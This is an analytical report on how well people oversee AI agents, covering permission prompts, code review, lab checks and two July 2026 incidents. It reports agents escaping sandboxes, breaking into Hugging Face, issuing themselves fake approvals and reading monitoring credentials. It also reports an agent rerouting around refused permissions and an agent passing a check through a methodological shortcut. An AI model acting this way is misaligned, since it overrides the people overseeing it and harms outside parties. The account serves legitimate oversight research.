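The bottom row matters most because it covers the commands the classifier missed, which are the ones a human backup is meant to catch. Testers caught 6 of those 116, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, which makes human review much less useful as a backup.

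The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline could be a selection effect, because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, the late group may contain more careless people. But even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure.

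If attention does run down, asking for approval more often can make oversight less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with each request, and the safest policy in that model asks about fewer actions than the maximum. This is a calculation, not a study of people, but it shows why asking about everything is a poor default even for someone who cares only about safety.

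Prompts also seem to reduce output. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project). Keen and productive developers may have been quicker to adopt it, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software. Still, a manager who believes both figures would conclude that the approver adds half a point of safety and reduces output by a fifth. On these numbers the approver isn't worth keeping, so the fifth condition fails.

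### Testers, developers and everyone else

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it together with the decision it supported. No outside group appears to have repeated it.

The testers also lacked knowledge the designers didn't have, which Mindell considers the main advantage of the person on the spot. A developer may know that a database is live, or that the job the agent wants to cancel belongs to a colleague. She also has to live with any damage, whereas a tester in an artificial environment has little to lose and could reasonably assume that the people who built it had made it safe. The experiment therefore measures whether people recognise commands that would look dangerous to anyone, the task on which a classifier should do best compared with people.

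The classifier has more trouble when the danger depends on what the user meant. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, an earlier version missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, and only the user knows what she consented to. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

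The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, so the study may overstate how many dangerous commands people catch in practice. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether a minority would have caught nearly all of them. If such people exist, a company could assign the reviewing to them, and approval could then catch more than it did in the study.

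Anthropic has weaker evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. One limitation is that a language model graded the harm. Another is that users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect the kinds of work they did in each.

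People did better in the closest thing to an outside test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches.

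In a second group, a model screened the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant, who blocked 53.9%. The two results are close. The model had flagged all seven actions, so a person approved each one that got through. Anthropic's classifier would have blocked an action it flagged. Yan's screening model also flagged three actions that the task required, so automatic blocking would have stopped those too.

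Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because they answered at most 18 prompts and supervising the assistant was their whole job. The prompts also described each action in plain language, with the data, the recipient or the amount of money. But the 59.6% and the 13.6% measure different things, since overreach is a looser category than danger. For example, most of Yan's participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach even though many real users would have been glad of it. At most, the comparison suggests that human approval works better when there are few requests and people can understand them.

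A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked the least. Yet all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, which suggests that this feeling is a poor guide to how much control users have.

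Yan's study matters for the October change because most Claude apps are not coding tools, and Anthropic notes that its own data are specific to Claude Code. Yan also mentions an independent test in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Requests about someone's email or travel are often unintentionally ambiguous.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little support for the idea that experienced and careful developers do better than hired testers. Of 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to mean much. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70%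 against 43%). Those who granted more autonomy did not make up for it with more safeguards. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

Field data show a milder decline in a different kind of review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from agents in public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest tenth of reviews than in their earliest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify the reviewers' relaxing, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to rule this out. Even the later approval rate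 is far below 97%. A pull request reviewer has finished work that she can run, and she is usually not in the middle of something else.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm. His approach doesn't rely on a person or the classifier to spot a bad command, but it limits what the agent can do.

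### From approving to monitoring

A defender of the human-in-the-loop thesis could say that all this tests the wrong thing. Pilots watch the autopilot and take over when necessary instead of approving each movement, and perhaps users of agents are learning to do the same.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, is the main evidence for this view. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. This rose to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

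Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. Newcomers approve every action and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The two surveys of developers partly fit this. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop their agents, but 40.2% also said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

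Interruptions do rise with experience, but the increase is small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Anthropic also plots approval and interruption against experience separately, which doesn't establish that the same people account for both trends. The same two curves would appear if some users approved by hand and interrupted often while others approved everything and never looked. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

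The reasons users interrupted the agent are more informative than the rate. They did so most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. This is valuable steering of a kind Mindell would recognise. But steering an agent towards a better result, or rejecting its plan, takes a different skill from noticing that it's about to do something harmful.

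Monitoring also works only if the person can act in time. A command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it, so the person watching can at best repair the damage. This is usually possible. In a sample of almost a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000. Coding mistakes are also unusually easy to catch and undo, because developers can test the results and go back to earlier versions. Anthropic warns that the shift to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

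The same study suggests that people are less involved in harder tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that made the estimates sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved.

The agent's own questions partly fill the gap. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Waymo's remote assistants similarly look when a car sends a request. In both cases, the machine directs the person's attention. This works well when the machine is unsure and recognises it, but a confidently mistaken agent has no reason to ask.

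Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that should have asked for permission. After he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. Agents often look for a permitted route after a refusal, and usually that's what the user wants. But he couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limit he thought he had set, which a person monitoring an agent needs to know.

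All of the autonomy data come from before the change of default. The experienced users in February had started with a product that asked about every action, and Anthropic suggests that some of them may have developed better instincts for when to step in. Most new users now start in auto mode and may never have that experience. It is unknown whether they will learn to watch an agent well without it.

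Anthropic concludes from the study that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Its later experiment supports the first recommendation, since a tester who approves five out of six dangerous commands would still satisfy a rule requiring human approval. The second recommendation still lacks a comparable test, which would involve planting harmful actions in sessions that run without prompts, on projects the developers care about, and counting how many the developers stop in time.

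## Experts checking agents' work: a software firm and a biology laboratory

People who review finished work have a better chance of catching an agent's mistakes than developers who answer permission prompts. They see a whole result instead of one command, they can test it, and they usually know the field. Among overseers of AI agents, they are the most like Mindell's pilots, who know the job and correct the autopilot when it goes wrong. Reviews by experienced engineers and practising biologists are therefore a fair test of the strong version of the human-in-the-loop thesis.

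### A software company doubles its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers to set a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would measure productivity by counting the pull requests merged into its product. It put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools, first Cursor and then mainly Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records the company shared from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

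The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be roughly four pull requests a month. Simply comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues.

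This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Output was flat in the months before each developer started using AI, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since a developer could have started using AI in the same month she decided to work harder.

The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by about 1.5. Two stricter methods put the gain from AI at only 14% to 18%, though they understate a gain that grows with practice. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

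Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests. The volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The left half of the table gives the share of pull requests that received each kind of review. The right half combines those shares with the growth in volume to give the number that received each kind for every 100 pull requests before the target.

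| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any review by a colleague | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No review by a colleague | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Review by an AI program | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no review from a colleague rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

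A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add. About half of all pull requests were already approved without comment before the target. Even when no colleague reviewed a pull request, the developer who directed the agent may have read it.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. But by April 2026 about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, and there were too many of them for everybody to read.

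The company caught up by letting work bypass its reviewers. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this threshold then fell. Among pull requests that a colleague had reviewed with comments, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose sharply. Late in the period, the company began to route pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Its target counted pull requests only once they merged, which also gave reviewers little reason to be thorough.

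### What flat revert rates can show

The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. To test whether AI-written code needed more repairs, the researchers tracked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written pull request. The developers were about five percentage points more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they were busier in general, not just with repairs. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality.

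The merge rate is poor evidence for this, because lenient reviewers also merge a lot. The revert rate is better evidence, because it depends on how the code works in use. If the unreviewed code had often caused problems that engineers or customers noticed within days, reverts would probably have risen.

But developers can only revert a fault that somebody has noticed, and colleagues were reading a smaller share of the code. A developer with an agent may also find it easier to write a fix than to revert the code. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers didn't have the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new code. Security holes can also go unnoticed for years, and the records end ten months after the target.

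Revert rates would also stay flat if human review had never caught many serious faults, or if the AI reviewers caught as many as people did. In either case, the human reviewers mattered less to the result than pilots do to a landing. Review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues, and revert rates would not show whether that had been lost.

This was one company, where conditions favoured gains from AI. The evidence on review in public software projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, output rose while human review comments per line of code fell.

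Other data suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than those written by people. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Projects that did skip review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests they sorted changes by risk. The findings may conflict partly because researchers count differently. A few huge projects can dominate a total across all pull requests, whereas *3100 Opinions* summarises each project before comparing them.

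### One fly in place of the group

Faulty code usually crashes or fails a test, but a scientific analysis can give the right number by the wrong method. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh came across a case of this in a computational biology laboratory they observed for the research organisation Data & Society. A team of biologists and computer scientists there tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The team sets a task, lets the agent finish without continuous monitoring, and then examines the output, the logs and the record of the agent's steps.

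In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the allowed margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded.

When the researchers went through the agent's steps, they found that it had skipped the averages for each fly and used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Anyone who checked only the output would have accepted it, and in the next experiment the agent might have picked an unusual fly.

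In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). Ryo first checked a plot of the positions of the left and right front leg tips. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, something went wrong earlier. To assign the labels, the agent calculates the leg's velocity, smooths the signal and applies a cutoff of 20, above which the leg is in swing. Ryo accepted that a trained classifier could be equally valid, but he can see a cutoff on the plot.

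An expert with a good plot can therefore check a long analysis at a glance, but some errors don't appear on the plot. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors and the curves look normal.

The team also tried to control the agent through its initial instructions. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution", so that the agent only assembled what the scientists had already worked out. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

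A scientist who only wants the analysis done would be glad if the prompt gave the agent the solution. But she can write the method into the prompt only if she already knows it and can guess where the agent will go wrong.

These scientists were better placed to check agents' work than most users, because evaluating agents was their job and they had built the tasks and the criteria for judging them. A researcher who gives an agent a new question has no reference answer to compare with. The cases come from one laboratory and are too few to show how often such errors happen. But they reveal a gap in the evidence from the software company, where a program that gets the right output by a bad shortcut would pass its tests and be merged, and nobody would revert it until the shortcut failed.

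The scientists found the shortcut by reading the agent's steps, which takes time. Passi and Singh cite the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to name two cities. At four words a second, a person would need half an hour to read the messages.

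### A thousand actions an hour

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each makes 20 tool calls an hour, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each call would need eight hours and 20 minutes to check the 1,000 calls the agents make in an hour. One reviewer could keep up with six agents, so the company would need nine reviewers working without breaks.

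Twenty calls an hour is slow for a coding agent. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had to click something every ten seconds, which is 360 requests an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can't keep up with even one agent at that rate.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this condition oversight saturation. They warn that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, adding reviewers or slowing or pausing agents. That would give reviewers time, but a company that pauses its agents loses some of the speed it bought them for.

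Reviewers can also check a random sample. In an hour, one person can check 120 of the 1,000 actions, or 12%, so she has an 88% chance of missing any single harmful action. Sampling works much better for recurring mistakes. If the same mistake occurs in ten of the 1,000 actions, she has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of seeing it at least once. With 20 occurrences, the chance is about 92%.

Copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so sampling works better for 50 agents than it would for 50 employees who each make their own mistakes. However, the reviewer must also recognise the mistakes she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the 72% drops to 46%.

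Even if all 120 sampled actions are fine, up to about 2.5% of the total, or 25 actions, could still be faulty at the 95% confidence level. Unless the agents wait for review, the reviewer finds a fault only after the action has happened. Like Waymo's engineers, she can then only prevent later faults.

Sorting actions by risk gives the most encouraging numbers. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person would need to review only eight of the 1,000 actions and could spend seven minutes on each. But the reviewer would never see an action that the sorting program wrongly marked as safe. Sorting by irreversibility would have missed the shortcut with the single fly, because averaging the wrong data doesn't delete anything.

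In batch review, the person judges the finished work rather than each step. If each of the 50 agents finishes one job an hour, the reviewer gets 50 jobs an hour, each with 20 actions. Checking every action at 30 seconds each would take her ten minutes a job, so batch review saves time only if she can judge the result faster than that. She usually can, because a pull request shows the final change without the dead ends, and Ryo's plot takes only a moment to read. But even at two minutes a job, reviewing an hour's work would take her 100 minutes. She also saves time by skipping the steps, which is where the biologists found the error.

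The software company had far fewer than 50 agents per reviewer. Its average developer opened two or three pull requests per working day, and human review declined when the load per reviewer merely doubled.

Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling people's understanding of the work instead of the agents' actions. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would stop developing it until they could. This would test an assumption behind the arithmetic, that the reviewer still understands the work.

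### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument that automation itself damages this understanding is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The paper is about people who supervise automatically controlled processes.

Bainbridge starts with designers who see human operators as unreliable and want to eliminate them. The first irony is that designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble once the system is running. The second is that when designers can't work out how to automate a task, they leave it to the operators. Operators may end up with what she calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them.

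The operator must monitor the system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires the skill to control the process by hand and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. But manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the finer points of timing, according to passages reproduced in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018). An operator who was experienced before the machine arrived may therefore be inexperienced after years of watching it.

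The operator also tends to have to take over when something is wrong with the process. She then has to take unusual actions, so she arguably needs more skill than before. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching to acting, and may have to take over at short notice without the full context. Bainbridge concludes that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

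Bainbridge and Mindell agree that people remain part of automated systems. In her introduction, Bainbridge quotes Bibby and colleagues (1975), who concluded that automated systems "still are man-machine systems". But she also explained how people can remain in a system while becoming less able to step in. On her account, the strong version of the thesis can stop being true while the weak version stays true.

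Her argument applies only partly to people who review agents' work. A code reviewer needs no finely timed hand movements, and an agent can usually wait while she works out what it has done, so she seldom has to take over at short notice. But she can lose the knowledge she needs to judge the work. Ryo could tell whether a plot was right because he knew how a fly walks, and an engineer who has written a lot of code knows where it tends to break because she has broken it herself. When agents write most of the code, she gets less practice, and a new recruit may get hardly any.

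### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also took part in the laboratory fieldwork, so the two works do not independently support each other.

They begin with the user, who has to do her own work while overseeing the agent. The record of what the agent does is long and scattered and changes quickly, so she falls back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. The more work she hands over, the less often she has to look for evidence, doubt a claim or solve a problem herself. She needs these habits to judge the agent, and as they weaken, she depends more on shortcuts and gets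 even less practice.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop that has no equivalent in Bainbridge's account. An autopilot does not learn from the pilot who supervises it, but developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by whether users accept the results. A tired overseer quickly approves actions whose explanations read well. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training reinforces whatever led to it, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next careless approval more likely, so the next round of training relies on even poorer feedback. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the developer rewards approval but wants correct actions that somebody has examined.

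In a worse case, a model learns from users' approvals which failures they tend to miss, and confines its own failures to those. The machine would then be working against the person, and so would fail the sixth condition for control, which every vehicle met.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and their evidence is about its individual steps. Users prefer and trust models that agree with them, and they give good ratings to conversations in which their beliefs or actions drift away from reality. But no study appears to have shown that training agents on careless approvals makes them harder to oversee.

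Agents' training also depends less on approval than the loop implies. Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' recent progress to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from results that a program can check. This weakens the loop, because a tired overseer has no influence on such a check. But the method has a similar flaw, since a program that checked only whether the final speeds were within the margin would have rewarded the agent for using a single fly.

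The evidence that people lose skill is better, but it comes from related situations. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. Reviewers need these abilities, and random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any survey. But the developers were learning something new, so the experiments show that using AI can hinder learning, but not that experts lose skills they already have.

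The clinicians who found fewer tumours unaided after three months with AI support are closer to Bainbridge's operators, since they already had the skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which brain recordings showed weaker connectivity among essay writers who used a language model, but writing essays is very different from reviewing code. In all these studies, people used AI to do a task. None measured whether people who oversee agents catch fewer of the agents' mistakes after a year.

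Some of the decline in review may have simpler causes than fading skill. The median reviewer at the software company commented on as many pull requests as before, which suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of time, though the count doesn't measure the quality of their comments. A company can fix a shortage of time by adding reviewers or slowing its agents, but if skill is fading, adding reviewers who have never done the work themselves won't help much. Attention can also recover. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

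### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow a multi-step plan as it runs. They also cite people's reports of struggling to pay attention, and argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The contrast with search engines is convincing. Self-reports are weaker evidence, and Anthropic's data show small signs of adaptation, with experienced users interrupting their agents somewhat more often than newcomers.

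Other critics think the problem lies in the tools, and that better explanations and logs would solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. But an explanation helps only a person who can still judge it, and people often trust a system more because it offers one, even when it is wrong. Ryo's plot supports both sides, because it made a long analysis easy to check, but only for someone who knew that a fly's legs alternate. Better tools also don't reduce a tired reviewer's hours or lighten her queue, which only her employer can do. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose changes at work as well as in software.

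Mitchell and colleagues reject the boldest objection, that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems, meaning that the systems reliably do what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such alignment and that existing rules require oversight now. They add that a flexible system serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. Training on users' ratings cannot solve the problem, they argue, because users rate fluent and agreeable answers highly, including those that make them less sceptical.

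These answers are reasonable for perfect agents, but a company can conclude that human review costs more than it saves even if its agents make mistakes. The software company never claimed that its agents had stopped making them. It gave much of the checking to other AI programs, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers.

AI reviewers can read every line at any hour, which no human team could do at that volume. But Reid and colleagues warn that programs built on the same model share blind spots, so an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. To find out whether the AI reviewers work, the company needs engineers who can examine a sample of the code themselves, and its engineers now get less practice at that.

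## Two incidents of July 2026: who noticed, when, and who could act

The coding agents at the software company and the agent in the fly laboratory made mistakes, but the mistakes stayed inside one organisation, and nobody found the agents trying to get past the people who checked their work. In July 2026, agents being tested for hacking ability did try to get past the people checking them, and their actions reached outside the organisations running the tests. Agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two weeks later, agents under evaluation at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive real people on the internet.

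OpenAI and AISI have published enough about their own staff, sometimes with times to the minute, to answer Mindell's questions about where the people were and what they did.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws. It left out the safety filters its public products have, to see the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no permission to use the internet or contact other agents. Most of the trouble came from OpenAI's unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

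OpenAI says in its August 26 technical report that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant to supply software, and they also used it to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI invited them to its offices, where they spent six days.

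Within hours the agents could produce the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. Nobody had asked for the attack, in which the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

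The agents also developed their own approval system, with words for hold, veto and consent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held off running code on Hugging Face's servers because its instructions didn't cover outside companies. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead as if it had received authorisation. Anyone who looked only at the procedure would have seen a request, a pause and an approval, but the approval came from a program with no authority to give it.

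### Where the people were

Logs record what the agents did and when, and Wijk and colleagues independently examined part of this activity. Almost all the information about what people knew and did comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigation did not cover the company's response. Times are in UTC.

| Date | The agents | The people |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Use the message board and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees instances of both |
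| June 26–27 | Gain administrator access to the internal service | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overload the service until it fails | Staff take it offline and cancel the agents' credentials |
| July 7–8 | Regain internet access and start a new message board | OpenAI has restarted the tests |
| July 11–13 | Break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
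| July 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data are affected |
| July 19 | Gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert at 12:03; staff begin to stop the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI discloses its role |

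Enough people were involved, and several of them saw part of what was happening. On-call staff traced the June 27 alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. But when the service failed a week later, the people leading the response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They closed what looked like an ordinary security hole and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8.

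Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes warnings that the company missed and failed to act on, which are different failures. In July OpenAI's staff lacked information, which better monitoring can supply, but on June 27 they had a good deal of information and decided to carry on. That decision probably looked reasonable, since a test that asks agents to hack will set off hacking alarms.

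Hugging Face did better. It found an intruder in its systems, began replacing the stolen credentials and told the public, all before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI. When OpenAI's staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files on July 20 and got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. People at the two companies established what had happened by comparing notes.

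### The delays and the agents' pace

The published timestamps allow a direct comparison:

| People at OpenAI | Time taken | Agents | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the late-May sighting to taking the service offline | About 40 days | From starting to cooperate to a way of cheating on every task | Under 4 hours |
| From the June 27 alert to taking the service offline | 8 days | From the first leak of a Hugging Face server's secrets to sharing credentials on the board | 26 minutes |
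| From the first leak at Hugging Face to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days | From running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| From the July 19 alert to the first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | From a "GO" to the deadline for acting on it | 6 minutes |

The four-hour figure comes from Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation.

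Nobody could have kept up by reading. At 30 seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files would take one person 583 hours, or about 73 working days, and the agents produced them in just over five days. Wijk and colleagues couldn't read them all either, and they also had about 1,300 extremely long agent transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". This used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

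The table only partly supports the view that the agents were too fast for human control. OpenAI had a week between the June alert and the outage, and a decision to stop a test takes minutes. During that week, the limit on human control was how people interpreted the evidence they had.

But stopping the run in June might not have been enough. Staff stopped the tests for about two days in July, and the agents found another way out almost as soon as testing resumed. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so closing off that access did not undo what the training had reinforced. A lasting fix would have required somebody to see that the problem was in the model as well as the service.

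Response speed did matter on July 19. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs, agents created a new administrator account and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent completed its evaluation challenge at 17:34, three minutes before responders began shutting down the runs. A response within an hour of the alert would have preceded all of these events.

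Stopping the model everywhere took longer still. OpenAI shut down the work it knew of that involved this family of models by July 23, and halted all training and use of the main research model on July 25. On July 29 it found another version from the family still running. OpenAI's responders could order a stop, but they first had to find everything the order covered, whereas the marine in Mindell's helicopter project had one aircraft to wave off.

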